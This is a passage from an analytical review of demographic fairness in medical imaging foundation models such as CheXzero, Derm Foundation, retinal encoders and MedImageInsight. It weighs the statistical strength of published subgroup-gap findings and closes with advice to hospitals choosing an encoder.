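CheXzero reads chest X-rays using written prompts, as MedSigLIP can, so it needs no trained head. It learned from X-rays and their written reports at a Boston hospital, without separate disease labels. To look for pneumonia, a user gives it an X-ray and the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and the model calculates which sentence is closer to the image. The model could still be biased, because the doctors who wrote the reports may have had different habits with different patients.

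Yang, who led the earlier study of 3,456 chest X-ray models, also worked with Liu and colleagues on *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), which tested CheXzero on five public collections. They were MIMIC (357,167 images), from the Boston hospital where CheXzero's training data originated; CheXpert (223,458); a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set (112,120); PadChest (160,736), from Spain; and VinDr (5,323), from Vietnam. Only MIMIC and CheXpert record race.

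The team focused on underdiagnosis, which occurs when a model classifies an ill patient as healthy. For a disease label, they measured the share of patients with the disease whom the model missed (1 minus the sensitivity). For "no finding", they measured the false positive rate, because a false positive on that label is an ill patient declared healthy. They chose each threshold on separate validation data by maximising Youden's J.

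Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUROC of 0.938 for pleural effusion, 0.919 for lung opacity and 0.917 for a widened middle section of the chest. But its gaps between patient groups were larger than the radiologists' for all three findings. The comparisons were between women and men, patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, White and Black patients, and White men and Black women. The model's gap exceeded the radiologists' by an especially large amount when White men were compared with Black women.

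The P values for these differences are very small, ranging for the widened chest from about 10⁻⁹³ for race to 10⁻²⁰⁶ for sex and race combined. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none. Yang and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which puts two sets of values in order and checks whether one set tends to be higher. They don't specify which values they ranked. A subgroup gap can't be calculated from a single X-ray, and the only repeated measurements of the gap they describe come from 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which are new samples drawn with replacement from the same images. The test therefore probably compared 1,000 resampled gaps for the model with 1,000 for the radiologists.

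If so, the P values are a poor guide to how certain the result is for new patients. Researchers can draw as many resamples as they like, and in a rank-sum test the P value's exponent grows roughly in proportion to the number of values. Doubling the resamples would turn a P value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ into about 10⁻²⁰⁰ without adding any patients, and the number of patients limits the evidence. Black patients account for about 5% of all CheXpert images. If the 666 test images had the same makeup, about 36 would show Black patients and about 15 would show Black women, and only images of patients with the disease would count towards the sensitivity.

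The comparison also slightly favours the radiologists, because the team compared a single model with the average of three doctors' results, which smooths out some of each reader's chance errors. The result gives good reason to suspect that CheXzero is less fair than experienced radiologists on these tasks, but three readers and 666 images are too few to measure the difference precisely.

In the far larger MIMIC dataset, CheXzero wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy (underdiagnosis) more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rate was higher still in combined groups such as Black women. Among women, it differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Testing sex and age separately would have hidden part of this difference. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, as one would expect if a single threshold suited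 some groups' scores better than others'.

CheXzero was trained on MIMIC, and the group sizes that Yang and colleagues report add up to the whole collection, which suggests that these results come partly from the model's own training images. They found similar disparities in CheXpert, the NIH set and VinDr, so the problem was not limited to MIMIC's Boston patients. They also saw a similar pattern in KAD, a second model that links images with text.

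The team also tested a wider range of findings, using 39,053 PadChest images that physicians had labelled by hand. They kept the 48 findings that appeared in more than 100 images and for which CheXzero had an AUROC of at least 0.7. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of them.

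The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, a finding present in only 102 images. If half of those images were of women and half of men, missing about 12 more images in one sex than in the other would produce the whole gap. Yang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points, but with about 51 images per sex, the margin of sampling error would be at least 11 points in either direction. The true gap could therefore be well below or above the published interval.

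The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes. The model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other. Tracheostomy tubes appeared in only 163 images. If the patients' ages matched those in PadChest as a whole, about 14 of these images came from the younger group and 38 from the older one. The doctor also already knows about the tube, a breathing device, so failing to label it is not the same as missing an illness.

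Small samples also affect the count of 31 findings. With 51 images per sex, a model that misses exactly 30% of cases in both sexes would still show a gap of more than 5 points over half the time by chance. A gap of that size in a common finding would be much harder to attribute to chance, so the count would be more informative if it covered only findings with several hundred images per sex. The age result is stronger, because chance is unlikely to produce gaps above 20 points in 45 of 48 findings. Part of the age gap may still have a clinical cause, since a disease can look different or be more advanced in an 85-year-old than in a 30-year-old.

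CheXzero's embeddings contain considerable information about a patient's sex, age and race. On 480 MIMIC images balanced by these attributes, a logistic regression head identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists who tried the same task did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information could explain the underdiagnosis, but they did not show that CheXzero's disease predictions relied on it.

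Two smaller experiments in the same study bear more directly on whether a base model's origin is enough to judge fairness. One compared CheXzero with a DenseNet trained on disease labels. The two were almost equally accurate on "no finding", with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.84. On MIMIC test images from Boston that neither model had trained on, CheXzero had the smaller gaps for every attribute and task. On the other four collections, the DenseNet generally had the smaller gaps. A buyer who relied on the Boston results would therefore often have chosen the less fair model for patients elsewhere.

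In the other experiment, the researchers changed only the prompt, adding the patient's group, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. A fairness test may therefore give a different result after the prompt is rewritten, even if the encoder stays the same.

### Google's skin encoder and skin type

The third case is Derm Foundation. Kiraly and colleagues cite a finding of no significant difference across Fitzpatrick skin types, which range from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). That finding comes from *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), by Rikhye, Loh and colleagues at Google and Stanford.

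Rikhye and colleagues tested a complete diagnostic system that ranks 419 possible conditions, using up to six photographs of a patient's skin and 25 other pieces of information, such as symptoms, medical history, sex and skin type. The team had trained the whole system, including the encoder, on 41,290 cases. They tested it on cases that Stanford's doctors had sent to dermatologists for advice between 2015 and 2021, and counted how often the correct diagnosis was among its top three suggestions. A panel of three other dermatologists supplied the correct diagnoses.

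Only 63 of the cases with a recorded skin type involved types V or VI. Of these, 53 had photographs taken in a clinic and 10 had photographs taken by the patient. In the clinic photographs, the system's accuracy was 62.3% for types V and VI (95% confidence interval 49.0% to 74.4%), 65.6% for types III and IV, and 66.8% for types I and II. In the patients' own photographs, accuracy was highest for types V and VI, at 75.0%, but with only 10 cases the 95% confidence interval was 34.9% to 96.8%.

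These results show no significant difference between the groups, but they do not establish that the system performed equally well for all of them. A rough calculation from the clinic figures puts performance 4.5 points lower for the darkest skin group than for the lightest, with a 95% interval from 18 points lower to 9 points higher. The study could easily have missed a gap large enough to matter to patients.

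In the clinic photographs, the Stanford dermatologists were right in 80.0% of cases with skin types V and VI and 74.5% of cases with types I and II. The system trailed them by about 18 points on the darkest skin and 8 points on the lightest. With 53 patients, this difference may be chance, but a fairness test should still consider how difficult each group's cases are, because equal accuracy is less reassuring if one group's cases were easier to diagnose.

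The study mainly examined disease mix. Rikhye and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of several factors on the system's errors. Errors were significantly associated with some categories of disease, but not with age, sex or skin type. When the researchers resampled the Stanford cases to match the disease mix in the training data, accuracy rose by 10 points for clinic photographs and 8.4 points for patients' photographs. Despite the lack of a significant association with age, sex or skin type, the journal version, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), calls for tests on a more diverse population and for validation specific to each intended use.

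A later study with public data supports their point about disease mix. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (*Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, 2026) tested heads on four frozen encoders, none of them Google's. An encoder they had trained on skin cancer reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across categories) of 0.62 on familiar cancer images and 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes and other non-cancerous conditions. On a separate task of telling malignant from benign lesions, the difference between the best and worst skin-type groups was 0.10 to 0.18, and the worst-served group was not always the one with the darkest skin.

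The two effects are not strictly comparable, because the tasks had different categories and different levels of chance accuracy. The skin-type result rested on only 55 to 77 test images per group. The difference between the best and worst of three groups cannot be negative, so even a perfectly fair model would show some gap in samples of that size. Kunwor and colleagues make a good case for checking performance by disease, but not for skipping the check by skin type. A clinic whose darker-skinned patients mostly have eczema could see a large gap between groups even if each disease were equally easy to recognise on all skin types.

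### The same encoder with other heads

Xu, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Efficacy of Foundation Embedding Models in Healthcare*, used Google's Derm Foundation encoder as most developers would, training logistic regression heads on its embeddings to separate malignant from benign lesions. They tested by skin type on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. It has 208 images of skin types I and II, 241 of types III and IV, and 207 of types V and VI. The lightest and darkest groups were matched to allow a direct comparison. Google confirmed to the researchers that Derm Foundation had not been trained on these images.

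Xu and colleagues first trained and tested a head within each group. The darkest group did about as well as the others. AUROC was 0.82 for the darkest group, 0.83 for the middle group and 0.78 for the lightest, and sensitivity was 56%, 62% and 49%, respectively. None of these heads would be safe for clinical use, since each missed more than a third of the malignant lesions.

They then trained the heads on one group and tested them on another:

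| Head trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types V–VI | Types V–VI | 0.82 | 56% | 7% |
| Types III–IV | Types V–VI | 0.68 | 35% | 18% |
| Types I–II | Types V–VI | 0.68 | 50% | 27% |
| Types I–II | Types I–II | 0.78 | 49% | 12% |
| Types III–IV | Types I–II | 0.76 | 63% | 28% |
| Types V–VI | Types I–II | 0.68 | 27% | 7% |

An FPR of 27% means about 43 false positives among the 159 benign lesions on the darkest skin, compared with about 11 for the head trained on that group. In the other direction, a head trained on the darkest skin detected about 13 of the 49 malignant lesions on the lightest skin, compared with about 24 for a head trained on the lightest skin.

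Each comparison kept the same encoder and kind of head and changed only the patients used to train the head. A larger training set cannot explain the better results within a group, because cross-validation holds back part of the data for testing and so left fewer images for training. Some of the advantage might come from photographs of the same patient appearing in both the training and test data. Even so, these results come close to showing directly that one base model can lead to quite different outcomes for the same patients, depending on what the next developer does.

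The embeddings suggest why. Xu and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.55 between two benign lesions on the lightest skin, 0.50 between a benign and a malignant lesion on the lightest skin, and 0.37 between a benign lesion on the lightest skin and one on the darkest. Skin type affected an image's position more than the diagnosis did, so a head trained only on light skin had few or no examples in the region where images of dark skin fell.

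*DermFM* (2025) also tested heads on Derm Foundation embeddings, with less favourable results for darker skin. The heads identified five conditions: melanoma, two other skin cancers, actinic keratosis and seborrhoeic keratosis, a common benign growth. AUROCs were high and performance was consistent across sex and age, but sensitivity was noticeably lower for skin types IV to VI. Giving those patients more weight in training and resampling the groups to equal size reduced the gap but did not close it. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to bias in the pretrained embeddings.

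The images came from two collections, PAD-UFES-20 and DERM12345. PAD-UFES-20 has very few cancers on darker skin. *LesionTABE* (Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu, 2026), which used this collection for a different model, counted 1,090 malignant images with a recorded skin type. Of these, 29 were type IV, 5 were type V and 1 was type VI. If *DermFM* calculated sensitivity for darker skin from those 35 images, each additional miss lowers the result by almost 3 percentage points, and would lower it by more if the test used only some of them.

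The three studies tested slightly different things. Google's model card for Derm Foundation lists one version, 1.0.0, created in December 2023. Xu and colleagues describe an encoder with the same architecture and embedding length, so they almost certainly used that version. *DermFM* names the encoder without a version number and probably used that version too. Rikhye and colleagues tested a system whose encoder has the same architecture, and Google cites their study as the source for Derm Foundation, but neither fact establishes that the encoder's parameters are identical to those of the public release.

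| | Rikhye and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | *DermFM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was tested | Complete system with photographs and 25 other items | Logistic regression on Derm Foundation embeddings | Small classifiers on Derm Foundation embeddings |
| Task | Rank 419 skin conditions | Malignant or benign | Identify five conditions |
| Data | Cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco area | 656 DDI images | PAD-UFES-20 and DERM12345 |
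| Darker-skin group | Types V–VI: 63 cases | Types V–VI: 207 images, 48 malignant | Types IV–VI: 35 malignant images in PAD-UFES-20 |
| Main measure | Correct diagnosis in the top three | AUROC and sensitivity | Sensitivity |
| Result by skin type | No significant difference | Similar within groups, worse when the head came from another group | Lower for darker skin, even after rebalancing |

The results are compatible. A system that is given the patient's skin type and ranks hundreds of mostly harmless conditions may perform similarly across groups, while a head that detects cancer from a single photograph does not. Rikhye and colleagues also had too few patients with dark skin to rule out a gap like the one in *DermFM*.

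The studies agree less about the cause. *DermFM* attributes the bias to the pretrained embeddings, but once Xu and colleagues had trained the head on dark skin, it could separate malignant from benign lesions there about as well as on light skin. The embeddings evidently contained much of the information needed, at least for that task. In PAD-UFES-20, 97% of the malignant images come from skin types I to III, so a head trained on that dataset learns about cancer almost entirely from light skin. The cross-group results from DDI suggest that such a head would do worse on dark skin even with a good encoder. Resampling would help only a little, because repeating 35 images adds no new cancers to the training data.

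This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies used different images and different tasks. A developer could test it by adding biopsied lesions on dark skin to the training set, keeping the encoder frozen, and measuring sensitivity again on new patients. If the gap closed, the local training data would have been the main problem. If the gap persisted with several hundred new cancers on dark skin, the developer would have stronger evidence that the encoder was at fault than any of these three studies provides.

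## Do larger, more diverse or more specialised base models give fairer results?

The choice of base model can make a downstream model fairer. Among eye patients under 40, for example, an encoder trained on data from many young people detected diabetic eye disease better than one trained mostly on data from older people. Stronger encoders have also narrowed racial gaps in tumour classification. But none of size, diversity or medical specialisation has reduced gaps in every study, and how fair an encoder appears can vary from test to test.

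### Two retinal models that learned from different patients

The cleanest evidence for origin comes from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*. They built one base model from 904,170 retinal photographs taken at Moorfields, the London eye hospital, and another from the same number taken in a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. Because they used identical training procedures, differences in the results should come from the photographs. The two sets of patients had little in common:

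| Share of photographs | Moorfields | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Female | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | 45.9% White, 18.7% Asian, 9.2% Black, the rest mixed, other or not recorded | All Chinese |

The team ran the comparison with two methods of self-supervised pretraining. They adapted each encoder in two ways, by fine-tuning it and by fitting a linear head to the frozen encoder.

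For most tasks, overall accuracy hardly depended on where the pretraining photographs came from. On Shanghai patients, the two encoders never differed significantly. On Moorfields patients, the London encoder was significantly better in 3 of 12 evaluations, all for predicting strokes from the retina. That task relies on subtle features of the blood vessels, and Zhou and colleagues recommend locally pretrained models for it where they exist. On six public datasets, the encoders performed about equally well in 18 of 24 evaluations.

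Results by age were different. The team tested how well both encoders detected diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retinal blood vessels, in Moorfields patients. With a linear head, the Shanghai encoder's AUROC was 0.073 higher than the London encoder's for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for patients over 70. The two did about equally well for patients aged 40 to 70. The same pattern appeared for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

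Ethnicity and sex showed no such pattern. The Shanghai encoder's pretraining data included no White patients, yet in one macular oedema comparison the encoder's AUROC for them was 0.111 higher than the London encoder's. In another comparison, the London encoder did better for Asian patients. The Shanghai encoder also did better for women on some tasks, although women made up a smaller share of its pretraining data.

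Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the patients' eyes and found that the branching of the retinal blood vessels differed significantly between age groups, even among Asian women alone. After similar adjustments, they found no significant differences between ethnic groups in the features they measured, and only one between the sexes. Underrepresentation may therefore harm a group most when its members' images look different from other people's. For these two encoders, patient counts by age would have been a useful guide to fairness, but counts by ethnicity would not.

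The team then changed the age mix by adding 300,000 synthetic photographs, matched to the ages of the young Shanghai patients, to 604,170 Moorfields photographs, and pretrained a third model on the mixture. This model detected retinopathy in young patients significantly better than the original London model, whether it was fine-tuned or used with a linear head. This is firmer evidence about age than the first comparison, because the London and Shanghai collections also differed in cameras, clinical setting and the amount of disease.

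Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times, with the training data in a different order each time, and based their P values on the variation between runs. The age pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training. However, the P values do not measure how much the results would change with different patients, which another hospital would want to know.

### Gains over weaker models

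Vaidya and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that changing the encoder in pathology models narrowed gaps that standard corrections had barely affected. They trained models on two public collections of tumour slides, mostly from White patients, and tested them on slides from more than 4,300 people with cancer. Their hospital group, Mass General Brigham, describes the study in *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*.

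The models were more accurate for White patients than for Black patients on all three tasks. The disparity was 10.9% for telling types of lung cancer apart and 16% for predicting a mutation that affects how brain tumours respond to treatment. For telling types of breast cancer apart, Mass General Brigham reports a disparity of 3.7%, while HealthITAnalytics' *Self-supervised foundation models mitigate bias in histopathology AI* reports 3%. Vaidya and colleagues first gave more weight to under-represented patients during training, which reduced the disparities only slightly. Self-supervised foundation models reduced them further.

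A buyer choosing between an older encoder and one of these foundation models would have good reason to prefer the foundation model. But gaps between groups remained, and some groups in the study had few patients. Mahmood, who led the research, called on regulators to consider results by patient group before approving such systems. A team at Harvard Medical School also found unequal performance by gender, race and age in four major pathology models. According to CLP Magazine, the models could infer patients' demographics from tissue slides, which human pathologists are not thought to be able to do.

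A better base model can also help every group without making their results more equal. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) used an electrocardiogram (ECG) foundation model to produce the inputs for a simple risk model. Across 16 subgroups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity, or clinical setting, this model had a higher AUROC than an existing model from Columbia in 14 and was about equal in the other two. That is a strong argument for using it, but if AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.85 in one group and from 0.70 to 0.75 in another, the gap between them would still be 0.10.

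Some developers try to build fairness into pretraining. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) describes one such ECG model. Its AUROC was only 0.8% higher for men than for women. Its specificity was above 90% for patients aged 10 to 90 but only 78% for children under 10, which means 22 false alarms for every 100 children without the condition. A children's hospital could not have learned about this false alarm rate from the comparison between men and women or from the aim of the pretraining.

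The amount of local data can matter as much as the encoder. *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?* tested this on images from Brazilian patients, using RETFound, the retinal model pretrained mostly on Moorfields images. The researchers balanced the data so that half the images showed diabetic retinopathy, which left 1,416 images from 1,097 people. They used about 850 images for fine-tuning and 425 for the final test. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design from scratch on the same images.

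With all the training data, RETFound's AUROC differed by 0.075 between the best and worst of four age groups. The gap for the network trained from scratch was 0.223. Between women and men, the gaps were 0.041 for RETFound and 0.118 for the other network. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with less data:

| Training images (approximate) | RETFound AUROC | Gap by age | Gap by sex | AUROC without pretraining |
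|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 0.917 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.653 |
| 637 | 0.865 | 0.164 | 0.006 | 0.631 |
| 425 | 0.813 | 0.139 | 0.002 | 0.628 |
| 212 | 0.689 | 0.240 | 0.0003 | 0.607 |
| 85 | 0.536 | 0.088 | 0.024 | 0.567 |

When the number of images fell from 850 to 212, the age gap more than tripled while the sex gap almost disappeared. The small age gap at 85 images is not evidence of fairness, because the model performed close to chance for everyone, with an AUROC of 0.536.

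The comparison favours RETFound, because few developers would train a large network from scratch on 850 images. Another pretrained encoder would have been a harder test. The results by age are also erratic, as expected when random subsets leave very few patients in the youngest and oldest groups. Still, developers choose foundation models largely because these models need few labels, and here the age gap was largest at 212 images, a quarter of the data, where the model still worked to some degree. A developer who fine-tuned RETFound on that many images would have had the same base model as one who used all 850, but a product that performed much less equally across age groups.

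### Medical images or everyday photographs?

Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, found that specialised base models gave less fair results than general ones. They compared six pretrained models, three trained on everyday photographs and three on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned each one on Stanford's CheXpert collection, using the same split of patients that Glocker and colleagues had used to test Google's encoder. They measured accuracy by the average AUROC over 14 labels, and fairness by the difference in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups.

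The medical models were more accurate but less fair than the models trained on everyday photographs. With the predictions of the models in each category combined, the medical ones had an average AUROC of 0.816, against 0.804 for the others. The gap between women and men was 0.014 for the medical models and 0.008 for the others, and the racial gap was 0.031 for the medical models and 0.029 for the others. One medical model, trained by reconstructing hidden parts of X-rays, had a larger racial gap than a network with no pretraining.

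These figures show a small trade-off, especially for race, where the two combinations differed by 0.002. Khan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so chance could account for a difference of that size. All three medical models had also seen CheXpert images in pretraining, so the results could be different at a hospital whose images none of the models had seen.

More pretraining reduced the racial gap somewhat. Khan and colleagues pretrained the same type of model on different amounts of data, then fine-tuned each version in the same way. Adding CheXpert to another US collection reduced the gap from 0.031 to 0.028, and training for 800 passes through the data instead of 200 reduced it from 0.036 to 0.030. But using all of CheXpert instead of 30% left the gap at 0.029, so more images of the same patient population may add little. Without confidence intervals, the evidence for any of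 these effects is modest.

Khan and colleagues also balanced the fine-tuning data. White patients make up 78% of CheXpert, Asian patients 15% and Black patients 7%, so the researchers discarded images until the three groups were the same size. After this, every pretrained model had a smaller racial gap than a network without pretraining. But the models pretrained on everyday photographs were still fairer than the medical ones in most comparisons, and the researchers attribute the remaining bias mainly to pretraining.

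That conclusion fits the differences between encoders, since all of them had the same fine-tuning data, but it is less convincing for the gaps they share. All six models did worse for women overall, for instance, and all did better for women at detecting fluid around the lungs. These shared patterns may well come from the Stanford images or labels, since the six models are quite different and balancing the groups doesn't remove faulty labels or shortcuts.

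Other teams have not found that training on everyday photographs generally gives fairer results. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI* (Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2025) compared chest X-ray encoders with DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs. The medical encoders' fairness gaps were similar to DINOv2's, and sometimes smaller. The two studies used different encoders, hospitals and measures, and the second did not fine-tune the encoders, so each result could be right for its own setting.

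It is not clear in advance which base model counts as specialised for a given use. In *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, Singla, Koos and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv2 with RAD-DINO, a Microsoft encoder for chest X-rays, and with two X-ray encoders of their own. RAD-DINO was best at detecting a collapsed lung. DINOv2 did best on X-rays of arms and hands, although it had not been trained on medical images.

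The amount of pretraining data is also an unreliable guide. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a brain MRI model on 1.55 million scans. It was more accurate on average than a rival trained on about 5 million, and it was the only one of four foundation models to beat a conventional network trained separately for each task. More data did improve accuracy within their own design. Data volume is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of one model than for comparing models from different developers. These results concern accuracy, which can rise without any change in fairness.

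### Many encoders on the same patients

*FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) made the broadest comparison, with 20 foundation models and 17 public datasets. Eleven of the models classify images, and the other nine outline organs or lesions. The datasets include X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, skin images and retinal photographs. Across the classification tests, the AUROC gap between groups averaged more than 0.05.

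Which group did worse depended more on the dataset than on the model. Most models were more accurate for women in MIMIC (the Boston chest X-ray collection) and a Brazilian retinal collection, but more accurate for men in two other collections of eye images. If bias in the encoder were the main cause, we would expect an encoder that favoured men in one collection to favour them in the others. The patients, images and labels in each dataset seem to have influenced the direction of the gap more than the model did, while the choice of model affected its size.

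The gap between women and men also varied with how developers used an encoder. On three datasets, linear heads on frozen encoders had an average AUROC of 0.761 and a sex gap of 0.005. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters, the average rose to 0.825 and the gap to 0.020. Khan and colleagues instead found that full fine-tuning reduced the sex gap of one model trained on everyday photographs from 0.026 to 0.009. *FairMedFM* covers different datasets and a different kind of fine-tuning from Khan and colleagues' study, so there may be no general rule. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* offers a more direct comparison because it uses the same encoder throughout.

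The gaps of 0.005 and 0.020 probably understate the gap at any single hospital. Each is the difference between women's and men's average AUROC across all three datasets, so gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. The models generally performed better for women in MIMIC and for men in an eye dataset. If women's AUROC were 0.06 higher in one dataset and men's were 0.06 higher in another, those two gaps would cancel completely.

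Jin and colleagues also tried three standard methods for reducing bias. With LoRA, one method, which penalises the model for encoding the patient's sex, reduced the gap from 0.020 to 0.006, but the average AUROC fell from 0.825 to 0.805. Resampling the groups to equal size hardly changed the gap. A smaller comparison, *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-ray Image Classification* (2025), tested four image-text models on chest X-rays balanced by age and gender, and also found that fine-tuning raised accuracy but left significant gaps.

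### Google's encoder and RAD-DINO

Two conference abstracts from 2025 compare Google's chest X-ray encoder with RAD-DINO and reach different rankings. Khosravi and colleagues used 243,331 images from MIMIC. They trained heads on each encoder to recognise X-rays with no finding, and trained a conventional network for the same task. A false positive here is an ill patient whom the model declares healthy. They calculated the difference in FPR between Black and White patients twice, first with labels that a rule-based program had extracted from the radiologists' reports, then with labels extracted by a large language model:

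| | FPR gap by race, rule-based labels | FPR gap by race, language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.085 | 0.068 |
| Google's encoder | 0.066 | 0.054 |

With the older labels, the conventional network's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.055 to 0.088, which includes the results for both foundation models, so the study gives little reason to rank the three. RAD-DINO with the newer labels had almost the same gap as Google's encoder with the older ones, so a developer could have gained about as much from better labels as from a different encoder. The newer labels reduced the age gaps even more, by 35% to 46%. Khosravi and colleagues do not say whether they also relabelled the test images. If they did, part of the improvement may come from how they counted errors.

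In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues tested the same two encoders and a third, CheXagent, on 1.3 million X-rays. Classification heads on the encoders labelled each X-ray normal or abnormal. CheXagent had the highest AUROC and the smallest average gaps. Google's encoder, which had the smallest racial gap in the other study, had the largest average gap in FPR, the rate at which abnormal X-rays were called normal (0.084, compared with 0.067 for CheXagent). RAD-DINO had the largest average gap in the opposite error, calling normal X-rays abnormal.

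The two results are compatible because an encoder can have a small gap by race and still rank last in an average dominated by age. Chavoshi and colleagues averaged gaps by sex, race and age, and the age gaps were by far the largest, reaching 0.278 for missed abnormalities and 0.298 for false alarms. Bardia Khosravi and Judy Gichoya worked on both studies, so the results are unlikely to differ because rival groups had different outlooks. A hospital concerned about Black patients and one concerned about young patients could reasonably choose different encoders based on the same evidence.

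*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports significant racial differences in false positive rates even with encoders pretrained on a racially balanced set of patients.

### One encoder, two body scans, two verdicts

Few base models have better reported fairness results than Microsoft's MedImageInsight. Codella, Jin and colleagues (2024, *MedImageInsight*) trained it on images from 14 medical domains, including X-rays, CT, skin photographs and tissue slides. On one set of chest X-rays, its AUROC was 0.858 for women and 0.851 for men. In a separate evaluation on chest X-rays from a clinical partner, they report that it was significantly fairer by age and gender than the other models tested.

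In 2026, *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* tested MedImageInsight on a different use, alongside Google's MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP, an encoder that learned from images and captions in medical papers. The researchers froze all three models and trained heads on CT scans of the arteries in the lungs. One task was to diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in those arteries, and the other seven were to predict patients' later outcomes.

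The models missed 63% to 80% of positive cases among patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% among those aged 75 to 90. The age gap was larger than the gaps by race or gender on all eight tasks. MedImageInsight's age gap was 33 percentage points before correction.

Codella and colleagues' results may still be correct. They measured AUROC on chest X-rays, while the 2026 figures are for missed cases on CT scans. A model can rank patients equally well in every age group but still miss more cases among the young when the same threshold is used for everyone. However, the threshold doesn't fully explain the cases MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP missed. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models*, a companion paper on the same data, reports an AUROC of 0.508 for both models in younger patients, which is hardly better than guessing. Lowering the threshold would flag more young patients,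 but it would flag healthy ones at nearly the same rate as ill ones.

The overall results barely showed this. On pulmonary embolism, all three encoders had AUROCs between 0.680 and 0.684, so they would have looked almost identical to a buyer. An older model designed for these CT scans reached 0.721.

The encoders also differed in how well the researchers could reduce the age gap. They trained the downstream model to predict disease while hiding the patient's age, a technique called adversarial debiasing. This reduced the gap from 33 points to 7 with MedImageInsight and lowered the AUROC by only 0.011, but it had no reliable effect with BiomedCLIP. The researchers suggest that the technique needs an embedding rich enough to separate signs of age from signs of disease. This is an advantage of MedImageInsight over BiomedCLIP, but only a team that had measured the gap would have known to reduce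 it.

Adding each patient's health records to the scan did not make up for a weak encoder. In most cases, it raised the AUROC by no more than 0.003. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records*, a wider study of hospital data, compares twelve foundation models and finds that combining several types of data generally improves predictions without introducing additional bias. However, a model can still have the fairness gap it had before the data was added.

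### What a buyer can infer

A hospital that screens mostly young people with diabetes has a good reason to try the Shanghai encoder before the London one. It still could not work out its own subgroup gap from Zhou and colleagues' figures. Among Moorfields patients, switching from the London encoder to the Shanghai one raised the AUROC by 0.073 for the young and lowered it by 0.047 for the old, which moved the gap by 0.12 in favour of the young. The effect of that change depends on where a hospital starts:

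| Hypothetical hospital | London encoder: young, old | Shanghai encoder: young, old | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.873, 0.853 | From 0.10 to 0.02 |
| B | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.973, 0.803 | From 0.05 to 0.17 |

The same switch nearly closes the gap at hospital A and more than triples it at hospital B. A buyer could not tell from the description of either pretraining set which hospital their own resembles. Even the shift of 0.12 was measured on only one task, with one type of head, in patients at one London hospital.

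When comparing the origins of encoders, a buyer should give the most weight to patient characteristics that change how an image looks, as age does in the retina, and to whether the supplier has tested the encoder on the same kind of scan and the same task. The total number of images and fairness results from other body parts deserve less weight. Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers behind the earlier study of 3,456 chest X-ray models, advises buyers in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* to evaluate outside models thoroughly on their own data, because a developer's fairness guarantees may not hold for a new population. With frozen encoders, a developer can fit a head to each of two or three candidates using the same local cases and compare the results, rather than choosing from documentation alone.

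## Can a base model be checked or cleaned once, so that later models need no test?

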